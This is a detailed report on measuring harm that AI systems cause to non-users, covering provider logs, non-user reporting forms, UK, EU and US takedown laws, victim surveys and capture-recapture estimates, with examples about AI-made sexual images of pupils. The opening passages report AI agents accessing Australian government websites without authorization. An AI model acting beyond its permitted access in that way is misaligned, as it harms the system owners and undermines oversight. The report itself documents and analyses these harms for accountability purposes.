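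OpenAI then waited another month to tell the agency. It says it wanted to finish investigating so it could give a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The email went to an inbox where the public can report security problems, and Services Australia's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. It took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear about the breach.

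Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, counts 54 days from the breach to its discovery and another 30 to the email. Providers should report these two delays separately because they have different remedies. OpenAI later discovered that its agents had also accessed a New South Wales government website in June, and it told the state after a 48-hour review (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026)). The company had become much faster at telling the owner, but it did not find the access until September 29, about three months after it happened.

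The harm in the Medicare case seems to have been small. The government found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, so the main harm was to Services Australia, whose staff had to investigate and secure the portal. Counting millions of Medicare patients as victims would exaggerate the harm, but counting only people whose records the agent accessed would give zero and leave out the agency.

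OpenAI's wider review shows how hard it is to search agents' logs after the fact. The company has 50 petabytes of records to check and is spending more than $500,000 a day on the work. IT之家's *旗下智能体频繁闯祸，OpenAI每天要烧掉超50万美元来调查* (2026) reports that OpenAI is using AI to work backwards month by month, looking for cases where a model accessed or changed a website or handled passwords and other credentials. *50 петабайт улик* (Antipov, 2026) reports that more than 100 organizations had received warnings by early October. That figure does at least count affected parties, and it may grow as the review continues.

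Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that Anthropic told an Australian parliamentary inquiry it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorized interactions with the country's government systems. A count of zero means little unless readers also know how many transcripts were searched and what share of known breaches the search method can detect.

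A website owner can investigate its own system, but a pupil who appears in a fake picture has nothing similar to check. Services Australia's security team, for example, confirmed the weakness that OpenAI had described.

### Where the logs stop

A log often doesn't show what the user intends. The editor's staff may be unable to tell whether a woman in a bikini picture asked for the edit herself or someone else made it to humiliate her. Tamkin and colleagues note that a user can also split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests to different models. Reviewers can label such cases "unclear" and publish a range. If 4,000 people are clear targets and another 1,500 may have consented, the range is 4,000 to 5,500.

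The provider also can't see what happens after the user downloads a picture, so the log looks the same whether he deletes it or sends it to the whole school. The log therefore shows how many people were *targeted*, which is not necessarily how many were harmed, and its severity label describes the picture, not the consequences. Some victims won't be in the log at all, such as a parent whom the user blackmails with a fake picture of their child.

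A provider's own logs can have gaps. Anthropic excludes certain customers from Clio, including trusted organizations whose contracts prevent it from retaining their data. Downloadable models such as Stability AI's leave no central log to search. If the image editor blocks half of its abusive users and they switch to a downloaded model, the editor's logs could show half as many people targeted even if just as many pupils appear in fake pictures.

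## Taking reports from people who have no account

A provider's log ends when a user downloads a picture, but the girl whose classmates are passing it around knows what happened next. By reporting it, she could alert the provider to harm that its classifier missed and help get the picture taken down.

### What an open channel needs

Most reporting tools are menus next to the content. Someone without an account often can't open the menu, and someone shown in a private edit can't see the content. A reporting channel open to everyone therefore starts with a public web form that doesn't require signing in.

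The form also has to help the provider find a picture that the girl can't link to. If a friend has sent her a copy, software on her phone can turn it into a *hash*, a short code calculated from the image, and send only the code. The provider compares the code with the hashes of pictures that its users have made. Some kinds of hash change very little when someone resizes or compresses an image, so a forwarded copy can still match. The girl doesn't have to show the picture to strangers, and if she is a minor, she avoids sending what may be illegal material.

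If she has only heard about the picture, she could submit the ordinary photograph she thinks her classmate used, and the provider could look for it among users' uploads. Someone reporting text could paste in a passage and name the person they suspect. Jane Doe, whose ex-boyfriend allegedly sent her the reports ChatGPT wrote about her, could have done this.

How much proof of identity a provider should ask for depends on what the reporter wants. If she asks the provider to delete a sexual picture and turns out not to be the person in it, little harm is done, so a way to contact her may be enough. If she asks how many pictures exist or who made them, answering the wrong person could help a stalker, so the provider needs a stronger check. A reviewer could compare a live selfie with the picture and then delete the selfie, which is less risky than storing a copy of her passport.

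A person should decide each report, as the New Mexico order would require of Meta for reports of unwanted sexual advances. A classifier may detect only a woman in a bikini, while a reviewer can read her explanation that she was wearing a school uniform in the original photo. She also needs a case number, a reply with the outcome, and a way to appeal to a different reviewer.

### What the laws require

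Laws in the UK, the EU and the US each require parts of this:

| | UK Online Safety Act, sections 20 and 21 | EU Digital Services Act, Article 16 | US Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Users and "affected persons" | Anyone | The person shown, or someone acting for them |
| What they can report | Illegal content and content harmful to children | Illegal content | Intimate images, real or fake |
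| Fixed deadline | 48 hours for intimate images, added in 2026 | None | 48 hours |
| Appeal if the provider rejects the report | No specific right | Yes, except on small platforms | None |
| Separate count of non-users' reports | Not required | Not required | Not required |

#### The UK

The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) is the most specific about non-users. Section 20 applies to services on which users can encounter each other's content. These must make it easy for users and affected persons to report illegal content. An affected person is someone in the UK who does not use the service and who is one of the following:

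- the subject of the content
- someone in a "class or group of people with a certain characteristic" that the content targets
- a parent of a child who uses the service or is the subject of the content, or another adult responsible for that child
- an adult helping another adult, who is a user or the subject of the content, to use the service.

Under the second category, a Muslim woman who has never used the service could report a faked crime scene that blames Muslims, even though it doesn't show her. The definition leaves out many people who are targets but not subjects, such as a shopkeeper who refunds a customer for faked damage.

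It also classifies people by whether they use the service, not by what they did in the incident. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who alleges that strangers used Grok to sexualize her photograph, has an X account, so she would report as a user, and a count of affected persons' reports would leave her out.

Section 21 requires a complaints procedure that is easy to use, including for children. Users can complain if the provider takes down their content. An affected person can complain about the content or about the provider's failure to meet its duties, but the act gives them no specific appeal against a rejected report.

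Section 23 requires providers to keep records of their risk assessments and safety measures, but not to count reports from non-users. Ofcom, the UK regulator, could probably ask some of them for that count. A minister told the House of Lords in April 2026 that Ofcom can require detailed information about how providers identify and take down illegal content (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

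Many AI services fall outside these rules. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites, and cannot generate pornography. Grok's public replies on X are covered because other users see them. But Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, reports that in February 2026 Ofcom found that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in the investigation of those images. The hypothetical image editor would have no section 20 duty to the pupils if its users couldn't share pictures with each other on it.

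Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* explains that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated content. The same act introduced the 48-hour limit for intimate images, which, according to the UK government, also applies to copies that are "substantially the same".

Ofcom's investigation of X, opened in January 2026, covers X's reporting and complaints duties. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) shows that the case was still open on October 14, with no findings. By then, Ofcom had set aside the questions about content harmful to children to focus on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

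#### The EU

Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store content for their users, to accept notices of illegal content from anyone. Senders must give the content's location, usually a web address, and their own name and email address. People reporting child sexual abuse can leave out their names. The provider must acknowledge the notice, tell the sender what it decided and how to challenge the decision, and disclose any use of automation. Under Article 20, larger platforms can't leave appeals entirely to software.

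X hosts the pictures that Grok posts there, so Article 16 covers them. It is less clear whether a chatbot company hosts a private conversation, or an image editor hosts the pictures in a user's private history. Even if they do, the person in the picture won't have a web address to give.

Platforms have to publish the number of notices they receive and the median time they take to act, but they don't have to say how many came from people without accounts.

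In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had broken the rules on notices, partly because Facebook and Instagram made people take unnecessary steps to report illegal content. The Commission's investigation of X over Grok, opened in January 2026, is mainly about whether X assessed and reduced the risks.

#### The US

The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing this on May 19, 2026. According to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), the penalty can reach $53,088 per violation. In its guide for businesses, the FTC says the law also protects people without accounts, and asks platforms to consider how those people can submit a request. It recommends giving each request a number and telling people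 the outcome.

The law covers only intimate images, which have to show nudity, sexual fluids or sexual conduct. That excludes most pictures of people in bikinis, so many of the roughly 3 million sexualized images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated Grok had posted would not qualify.

The law applies to a public service if it is mainly a forum for users' content, or if it publishes, hosts or makes available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of business. An ordinary image editor may meet neither condition. The day after enforcement began, the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to "nudify" services, which undress people in photographs. It wrote that the services appeared to be covered and to lack a removal process, but that this was not a formal finding. A removal process would be of limited help to a pupil whose classmate had made such a picture of her, because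 the service could delete its copy while he kept his.

Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance* reports that Meta, X, Snapchat and other large platforms had received reminders before the deadline. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited complaints about platforms that had missed the 48-hour limit. There is no known FTC lawsuit under the act.

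A victim also has to provide a lot to make a valid request. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists a signature, enough information to locate the content, a statement that the person didn't consent, and contact details. A girl may be willing to give these to Playboy or Instagram but not to the nudify app that her classmate used.

### OpenAI's forms

OpenAI accepts some reports from people without accounts. Anyone with the link to a shared ChatGPT conversation can report it without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* OpenAI has a general form, *Report Content*, for other content. It asks for web addresses "where available", so a person could describe a private conversation instead, but OpenAI warns that it may not be able to act without enough information.

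Jane Doe could fill in this form quite well, because she had the documents and knew who had made them. She should then get an acknowledgement. According to the form, if OpenAI acts, it will notify the "content owner", presumably her ex-boyfriend. OpenAI doesn't promise to notify the person who reported. Reports are confidential, but her ex-boyfriend could probably guess that she had sent this one.

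The form is harder to use for someone harmed by an act that the system aided. For example, a grandparent who paid a scammer after hearing a cloned voice has no output to link to.

OpenAI also has a form for complaints that it isn't complying with the UK's Online Safety Act. OpenAI addresses the form to "a UK user", although section 21 of the Act gives affected persons the right to complain too. It has a similar form for users who live in Australia. A non-user who completes either form might be counted as a user in the statistics.

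### Routes outside the company

Victims can also go to an organization that deals with many companies at once. StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults create a hash of an intimate image on their own device. Participating platforms then look for matching images. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs a similar service for pictures of people under 18, called Take It Down, the same name as the law. The FTC suggests in its business guide that platforms share hashes with both services.

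A shared service can also give a better count of victims. If a woman's picture appears on ten platforms and she reports it to each, the platforms will record ten reports between them, but a central service could count her once. The UK government doesn't want victims to have to report an image more than once. Its *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes a duty on ministers to designate a registry, and mentions the Revenge Porn Helpline as a possible choice.

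A hash doesn't show which AI system made an image. Someone who appears in 80 different fake pictures needs 80 hashes, and she must have a copy of each picture to create its hash. Platforms that don't participate won't check for any of these hashes.

Hotlines can take reports from people who have no copy of the material they are reporting. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, accepts anonymous reports of child sexual abuse material, and its analysts examine the content themselves. If a fake picture of a pupil was online, her friend could report it this way. If it was only in a private group chat, the analysts might not be able to see it.

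*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard report for flaws in AI systems, legal protection for people who look for flaws in good faith, and a center to pass reports to every developer affected. These measures could help a provider fix an editor that undresses people, but one flaw report might cover all 4,000 people in the hypothetical example. The provider would still need a separate way for each of them to ask for help.

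### What to record

A form can identify non-users by asking whether the reporter has an account and whether they took part in making or requesting the content. Al-Khatahtbeh would answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so the provider could count her as a non-user in that episode.

The provider can then publish these figures separately for users and non-users:

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
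|---|---|---|
| Share from non-users | Non-users' reports ÷ all reports | It rises when the form becomes easier for non-users to find |
| Time to resolution | Median time, and the time within which 90% of reports are resolved, including those still open | Leaving out open cases hides the longest waits |
| Share upheld | Reports upheld ÷ reports decided | A provider that removes everything scores 100% |
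| Repeat victims | People who report new content after an earlier removal | A victim who gives up stops being counted |

Response times for users and non-users should be measured separately because a fast average can hide a slow group. In May 2026, X promised Ofcom that it would review suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and assess 85% of it within 48 hours of a user's report, according to News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026). Ofcom received X's first quarterly report on this in October (Ofcom, 2026). If a company made the same promise for all reports and dealt with 85% of them immediately, the other 15% could wait an average of 160 hours, nearly a week, without breaking the promise. If non-users sent fewer than 15% of the reports, all of theirs could be in that slow group.

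A provider also has to count people separately from reports. Suppose 260 people each send the image editor's provider one report and another 40 each send six, for a total of 500 reports from 300 people. Removing each picture isn't enough for the 40, because someone is evidently still making pictures of them.

### When reports rise

A provider that accepts reports from non-users will probably receive more complaints, and may look worse than a competitor that doesn't. In the image editor example, accepting reports from everyone who traces a picture raises the number of reports from 120 to 300 a month, although the number of people targeted stays at 4,000.

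The provider can separate better access from more harm by opening the form in half of the country first. Suppose the north and the south each send 60 reports a month, and the form opens only in the north:

| What changed | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Better access in the north | 150 | 60 | 210 |
| 2.5 times as much harm everywhere | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Better access in the north and 50% more harm everywhere | 225 | 90 | 315 |

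Access didn't change in the south, so the change in reports there reflects the change in harm. In the last row, reports from the south rise by a factor of 1.5 and reports from the north by a factor of 3.75, so better access accounts for a factor of 3.75 ÷ 1.5 = 2.5. Researchers used the same reasoning to compare German towns. The method fails if people in the south hear about the form and use it too, or if harm rises in only one half. With about 60 reports a month, chance alone would typically move the number by about 8, so a doubling is much easier to detect than a 10% increase.

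If the form has already opened everywhere, the provider can check when users made the reported pictures. If the form opens in June and many reports are about pictures from March, some of the reports come from a backlog. The provider can also divide the number of people who report by the number of people its logs show were targeted. If that share rises from 3% to 7.5%, better reporting explains the increase in reports. If it stays at 3% while the number of reports rises, the logs should show more people targeted.

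### False and abusive notices

People can misuse an open form to remove a critic's post or to harass someone with repeated complaints. The best evidence on how often people send bad notices comes from copyright law. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million requests, most of them automated requests to Google Search. Nearly 30% of the sampled requests were of questionable validity, and about 4% targeted material that clearly didn't match the copyrighted work.

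Those figures are a poor guide to reports from victims of fake nudes. The copyright requests came mostly from companies that send them in bulk, while a victim usually reports a few pictures of herself and has to discuss something humiliating to do so. She is probably less likely to send a false report, but nobody seems to have measured this well.

Providers also reject or ignore valid reports. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as copyright violations and half as nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day, but none of the 25 reported for nudity within three weeks. When a provider upholds few reports, it can therefore mean that the provider handles them badly rather than that the reports are false.

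The Take It Down Act may push that share in the other direction. Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained* notes that a platform generally isn't liable to the person who posted an image for removing it if the platform reasonably believed the law covered it. Wrongly refusing a request can cost the platform $53,088. If a wrongful removal costs it $100 in lost goodwill, removal is cheaper whenever the request has more than about a 1 in 500 chance of being valid. The FTC won't penalize every wrongful refusal, as this calculation assumes, but even a small chance of a penalty favours removal.

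To estimate how many reports are valid, the provider could have different reviewers re-review a random sample without seeing the first decision. It should publish how often valid reports were rejected and invalid ones accepted. It can also limit abuse without closing the form to honest reporters. Under Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, for example, platforms must, after a warning, temporarily stop processing notices from people who frequently send clearly unfounded ones.

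### People who never find out

The 2,800 people in the image editor example who never learn of the pictures can't report them, however good the form is. The provider could try to tell them, but its logs may contain their faces without their names. A message could also frighten someone whose picture never left one user's phone, or reach a parent who made the picture. Letting people check whether anyone has edited their photographs would avoid unwanted messages, but a pupil who suspects nothing has little reason to check.

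## Surveying the groups at risk

In the image editor example, 1,200 of the 4,000 people targeted in a month know about the pictures, but only 120 of them report the pictures to the provider. The other 1,080 might tell someone who asked. A *victimization survey* asks a sample of people whether anyone has done certain things to them, and researchers scale the answers up to the whole population.

### What crime surveys add to police records

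Governments use these surveys to estimate the dark figure of crime. The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews people aged 16 and over in their homes. The ONS, the UK's statistics office, released its latest results in October 2026, along with official records of the same crimes:

| Crime | Survey estimate for one year | Official record |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4.5 million incidents | 348,944 direct reports |
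| Stalking | 1.9 million people | 142,918 offences |
| Robbery | 54,000 incidents | 57,193 robberies of personal property |

The national reporting service received about one direct report for every 13 frauds. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* cites a higher share, one in seven, for the year to September 2024, but that figure includes reports to the police.

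The police figure for stalking counts offences, while the other figure counts victims. Even if every recorded offence had a different victim, the police would have recorded the stalking of only about one victim in 13, though they may have filed some cases under harassment.

The survey also measures trends better than counts of reports do. UK Finance, a banking industry body, passed on 79% more fraud reports than the year before, mainly because its members had become more involved. The survey's estimate of fraud rose by only 11%.

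For robbery, the survey found slightly less crime than the police recorded. This is partly because police figures include victims under 16, but the main problem is that very few people in the sample have been robbed, so the estimate fluctuates from year to year. The ONS therefore prefers police figures for robbery. Surveys of rare AI harms also reach few victims, so their estimates are unstable too.

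The US has a similar survey, in which victims also say whether the police heard about the crime. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, found that the police heard about 48% of violent crimes and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, estimated that there were 2.16 million violent crimes, excluding simple assault, in 2025. Police data showed 1.12 million, according to WYDaily (2026).

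Unreported crime explains only part of that gap. Lohr (2025) points out in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* that the survey and the police define some crimes differently. The survey also omits children under 12, homeless people, tourists, and people in prisons and nursing homes, all of whom can appear in police figures.

### Whom to ask

A random national sample is nearly useless for measuring the image editor's harm. A sample of 10,000 residents would include, on average, 0.8 people whom the editor's users had targeted and 0.24 who knew they had been targeted. The chance that it would include nobody who knew is 79%. The US crime survey normally interviews about 240,000 people a year, and even a sample of that size would include only about six who knew.

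*Oversampling* means interviewing more members of a group than a proportional sample would include. If researchers interview 10,000 secondary pupils, they can expect about 100 to have been targeted, of whom 30 know they were targeted. They will estimate the monthly rate at 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.4%.

The true rate is 1%, well outside that range. A margin of error accounts for chance variation in who is sampled, but not for pupils who don't know what someone has done to them. Dividing the estimate by 30%, the share of affected pupils who know, would correct it. But the researchers can't get that percentage from the survey, because the 70 affected pupils who don't know answer "no", just as unaffected pupils do.

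The margin is also too narrow if the pupils come from a limited number of schools, because one boy may target several girls in his year. Clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of pupils interviewed per school, and ρ is the correlation between two pupils at the same school. With 100 pupils in each of 100 schools and a ρ of 0.02, the design effect is about 3, and the margin widens to roughly 0.1% to 0.5%. Interviewing 20 pupils in each of 500 schools would lower the design effect to about 1.4 but cost more.

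Oversampling pupils does little to improve the estimate of the national total. Suppose the researchers also interview 10,000 other residents, each of whom represents 4,970 people. Probably none of them knows of a picture, but even then, by the rule of three, there could be as many as 15,000 victims outside the schools who do. If one of these residents says yes by mistake, the national estimate rises by about 5,000, which is more than the real number of victims. Publishing the rate for pupils separately is much safer.

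The results also depend on who takes part. An adult survey like the English one leaves out most secondary pupils, and a classroom survey misses girls who have stopped going to school because of the pictures. In the US survey, 53% of eligible households took part in 2025, and interviewers reached 78% of the eligible people in them, so about 59% of the intended respondents did not respond. If pupils who know of a picture were half as likely to respond as other pupils, the estimate would fall from 0.3% to about 0.15%.

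### Groups without a list

Researchers can use school lists to survey pupils, but there is no such list of women whose ex-partners are obsessed with them, or of members of a minority blamed through a faked crime scene.

Researchers can add a screening question to a large general survey and continue only with people who belong to the group at risk. This gets expensive when the group is small. Interviewers have to screen 100,000 people to find 500 members of a group that makes up 0.5% of the population.

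*Respondent-driven sampling* is cheaper. Researchers give a few members of the group a limited number of invitations each to pass on to other members, who then do the same. People with many contacts are more likely to be invited, so analysts give their answers less weight. This could work for a close-knit minority in one town, but it would work badly for stalking victims, because they may not know any other victims and an invitation could reveal that someone is one.

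Another option is to ask people about their acquaintances, a method called *network scale-up*:

estimated rate = victims whom respondents know of ÷ all the people whom respondents know

Suppose 1,000 pupils each know 100 other pupils, and between them they mention a victim 400 times. The estimate is 400 ÷ 100,000, or 0.4%. Several pupils may mention the same girl, but this doesn't bias the result because each of them also counts her in the denominator. The method's main advantage is that it can include some people who would answer "no" about themselves, since classmates may have seen a picture that the girl hasn't. But classmates also pass on false rumours, and they never hear about pictures that one boy keeps on his phone.

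### Wording, recall and privacy

A question for pupils might read: "In the last month, has anyone made or changed a picture or video to show you naked or in a sexual way, without your agreement?" It doesn't name a product because a pupil who has seen the picture usually has to guess which tool made it. It also leaves out the word "deepfake" because a girl might not use that word for a fake picture of herself in a bikini.

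The wording of survey questions can change the results a lot. In 2024, the US National Crime Victimization Survey gave a random half of its households the old questionnaire and the other half a new one. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, says the new version describes behaviour more specifically and asks people to answer yes or no to each example separately. The rate of rape and sexual assault was 2.0 per 1,000 people with the old questions and 3.2 with the new ones, while the robbery rate was 2.2 with both. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, notes that the difference was generally greater for crimes that often go unreported. Sampling error may account for part of the difference, but anyone surveying pupils should expect a vague question to miss victims.

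A longer *recall window*, the period that a question covers, can capture more cases but makes answers less reliable. The US survey asks about the last six months and the English one about the last 12. Over a year, 10,000 pupils would include between 30 and 360 who knew of a picture, depending on whether the editor's users kept targeting the same pupils or chose new ones each month. With 360 rather than 30, the margin of error would be about 10% of the estimate instead of 36%. But people forget more events over a longer period, and they also remember old events as more recent than they were. This second error, called *telescoping*, inflates the estimate.

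People disclose more when they don't have to answer aloud. They under-report domestic and sexual abuse to interviewers, so the English survey has respondents fill in their own answers to the questions on domestic abuse, sexual victimisation and stalking.

Children may need privacy from their parents in particular, partly because a parent may be the perpetrator. In *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, by Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, 62% of young people who hadn't been victims said they would tell a parent if it happened to them, but only 34% of victims had told one. UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026), a report on online sexual abuse in 21 countries, found that some children had stayed silent for fear of losing their devices. A few told an interviewer about the abuse before telling anyone else.

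Pupils should answer on a screen that nobody else can see. Every pupil should get the same number of questions, so that classmates can't tell from how long someone takes whether they said yes. The researchers also have to decide which disclosures they would pass to the authorities, and tell pupils what those are before the first question.

### Surveys of sexual deepfakes

The best-known estimate comes from a study by UNICEF, INTERPOL and ECPAT, a network that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. According to UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. The researchers surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, then multiplied each country's rate by its estimated number of children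 who use the internet.

In some countries, the rate was 1 in 25, or about 40 children in a sample of 1,000, with a margin of error that spans at least 2.8% to 5.2%. If a country has 15 million children online, each child in the sample represents 15,000, so a few mistaken answers in the largest countries could change the total noticeably. UNICEF Innocenti, drawing on the same research project, puts the total at over 1.1 million in nine countries.

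The project also asked whom children had told, but these figures cover all kinds of online sexual abuse together. Fewer than 1% of cases reached the police, a social worker or a helpline. In more than 40%, the child had told nobody, so neither a provider nor the police could have learned of the abuse from the child.

An earlier baseline comes from *Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. These are the main results side by side:

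| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | Over 16,000 adults in ten countries | Being a victim of deepfake pornography | 2.2% |
| UNICEF and partners | About 1,000 internet users aged 12–17 per country | Sexual deepfakes of them in the past year | Up to 4%, depending on the country |
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13–20 | Deepfake nudes of them by someone else | 5.9% of teenagers |
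| George Mason University | 557 people aged 13–18 in the US | AI-made sexual images of them without consent | Over a third |

Thorn gives its result as 1 in 17 in *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth*. The last row comes from Audacy's *Deepfake nudes have victimized one-third of teens*.

Much of the variation is unsurprising. Adults are probably less likely than teenagers to have classmates who make such pictures, and the tools became far easier to use after Umbach and colleagues' survey. UNICEF asked about one year, while Thorn's result isn't limited to a year. Sexual deepfakes may also look rare in a survey that covers several kinds of abuse. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), another multinational study, found that digitally altered images were the least common kind of abuse and threats to share images the most common. It warns that victims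 may not know about images made or shared in secret.

The gap between the Thorn and George Mason figures is harder to explain, since both surveys covered teenagers. The margin of error on a sample of 557 is about four percentage points, so chance alone can't explain the difference between 6% and more than a third. The abuse may have become more common between the surveys, or they may have recruited different kinds of teenagers or asked different questions. Splitting one sample at random and asking each half a different version of the question, as the US crime survey did, would show how much the wording matters. Until someone does this, multiplying either figure by the number of American teenagers would be risky.

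Thorn's results on acquaintances provide a rough check. If 1 in 17 teenagers were victims and they were spread evenly, a teenager who knew 20 others well would have a 70% chance of knowing at least one victim. Only about 1 in 8 said they knew one. Most victims probably don't tell their friends, but some reported cases could also be mistakes.

Questions about perpetrators need even more care. The Star's *More than 1 in 10 US students say they know of peers* (2024) reports that between 1 in 9 and 1 in 5 students in an earlier Thorn survey knew of classmates who had made deepfake nudes. The range is wide because some students said neither yes nor no. Many students may also know of the same boy, so the figure doesn't measure the share of students who make such pictures.

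### Fraud and stalking with AI

No national crime survey appears to publish an estimate of AI-aided fraud or stalking. The English survey covers both crimes, but the ONS doesn't say how many of the 4.5 million frauds involved AI, or how many of the 1.9 million stalking victims were stalked with its help. Most of the recent rise in fraud came from bank and credit account fraud, a broad category that includes the use of cloned cards, so the rise can't be attributed to cloned voices.

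A survey could still ask victims about what they can observe, such as whether a fraudulent caller sounded like someone they knew, or whether a stalker had sent long documents about them to their friends or employer. A human impersonator or a diligent stalker could do these things without AI. A sharp rise in such reports after cheap voice cloning became available would suggest that AI was involved, but it wouldn't give the number of AI-aided crimes.

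### False positives

When a harm is rare, a few mistaken answers can outnumber the real victims. Suppose that 1% of the pupils who know of no picture say yes anyway, because they misread the question or think it's funny:

measured rate = share who know and say yes + false-yes rate × everyone else

= 0.3% + 1% × 99.7% ≈ 1.3%

Of the roughly 130 pupils who say yes, 100 are wrong. If the false-yes rate were 0.7%, the survey would give the true rate of 1%, even though 70 of the 100 positive answers were mistakes. The same errors have little effect on the estimate for a common harm. If 14% of boys had been bullied in the last week, a 1% false-yes rate would raise the estimate only to about 15%.

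The same reasoning applies to the UNICEF study. A 1% false-yes rate would account for only a minority of the reports in a country where 4% of children reported a deepfake, but it could account for all of them in a country where 1% did.

The US crime survey reduces such errors in two stages. It uses short screening questions to identify possible victims, then a detailed report on each incident to classify it. Suppose similar follow-up questions about a picture removed 90% of the false answers and 10% of the true ones. About 27 real victims and 10 mistaken pupils would remain, for an estimate of 0.37%. Researchers can also ask pupils whether they have used an app that doesn't exist. The share who say yes gives a rough idea of how many are answering carelessly.

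### Unknown tools and late results

Even careful survey respondents can rarely identify the system that harmed them. A young woman in Montenegro told UNICEF Innocenti that she had opened a picture at school, sent by a fake Instagram profile, and seen her own head on someone else's body. She could name Instagram in a survey, but she couldn't tell from the picture which software had made it, or whether the software used AI at all. It is therefore much easier to estimate from surveys how many people experience a harm than to estimate how much of it each provider's systems caused.

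The results also arrive slowly. Thorn's *2025 youth perspectives on online safety* (2026) came out in July 2026. The US government doesn't plan to publish its final crime survey estimates for 2025 until 2027. Grok's surge of sexualized images on X lasted a few weeks, so even a survey that detected it would probably have come too late to help anyone decide whether to switch the feature off.

A smaller survey every month would be faster but much less precise. With 1,000 pupils, researchers could expect to find three who knew of a picture. If the editor's users targeted twice as many pupils the next month, the expected number would rise to six, but there would be about an 8% chance of finding six or more even if nothing had changed.

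## Combining the sources and reporting the result

A provider's log could reveal a doubling of targets within days, but a log covers only one service. The sources differ in whom they can include:

| Source | People who don't know | Pictures made with other companies' tools |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's log | Yes | No |
| Reports to the provider | No | Rarely |
| Hotline cases | No | Yes |
| Survey | No | Yes |

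No source covers everyone, but an analyst can learn more by checking which people appear in several of them.

### Estimating a total from two overlapping lists

*Capture–recapture* estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between two lists. In *Modern Slavery* (Silverman, 2014), the statistician Bernard Silverman explains it with a fish pond. You catch 100 fish, mark them and release them, then catch another 100. If 20 of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the pond, so the pond holds about 500. The general formula is:

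estimated total = people on list 1 × people on list 2 ÷ people on both

In the image editor example, 120 people report a picture to the provider. Suppose 300 people contact a hotline, and 30 of them also reported to the provider. The estimated total is 120 × 300 ÷ 30 = 1,200 people, with a 95% range of roughly 850 to 1,550 when accounting only for chance.

This is the number of people who know about the pictures, not the 4,000 whom users targeted. The other 2,800 could not have appeared on either list.

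*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (Dulce Rubio, Kennedy and Jewell, 2026) sets out the four assumptions the formula depends on. Nobody joins or leaves the population between the two lists, everyone has the same chance of appearing on a given list, appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other, and the analyst matches people correctly.

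Victims are unlikely to behave so neatly. Suppose that a third of the people who know about a picture have a parent to help them, and that those people are four times as likely to use either route:

| | People who know | Report to provider | Contact hotline | Do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a parent's help | 400 | 80 | 200 | 40 |
| Without | 800 | 40 | 100 | 5 |
| Total | 1,200 | 120 | 300 | 45 |

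The lists are as long as before but now share 45 people, so the estimate falls to 120 × 300 ÷ 45 = 800. Binette and Steorts (2021) prove in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* that with two lists, this kind of difference between people makes the estimate too low in large samples.

If both lists record who had help, the analyst can apply the formula to each row separately, which gives the correct answers, 400 and 800. But the second estimate relies on only five people who used both routes. If there had been three, it would have been 1,333.

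Matching errors usually raise the estimate. A girl might give the provider an email address and the hotline only her first name. If the analyst misses 10 of the original 30 matches, the estimate rises from 1,200 to 1,800.

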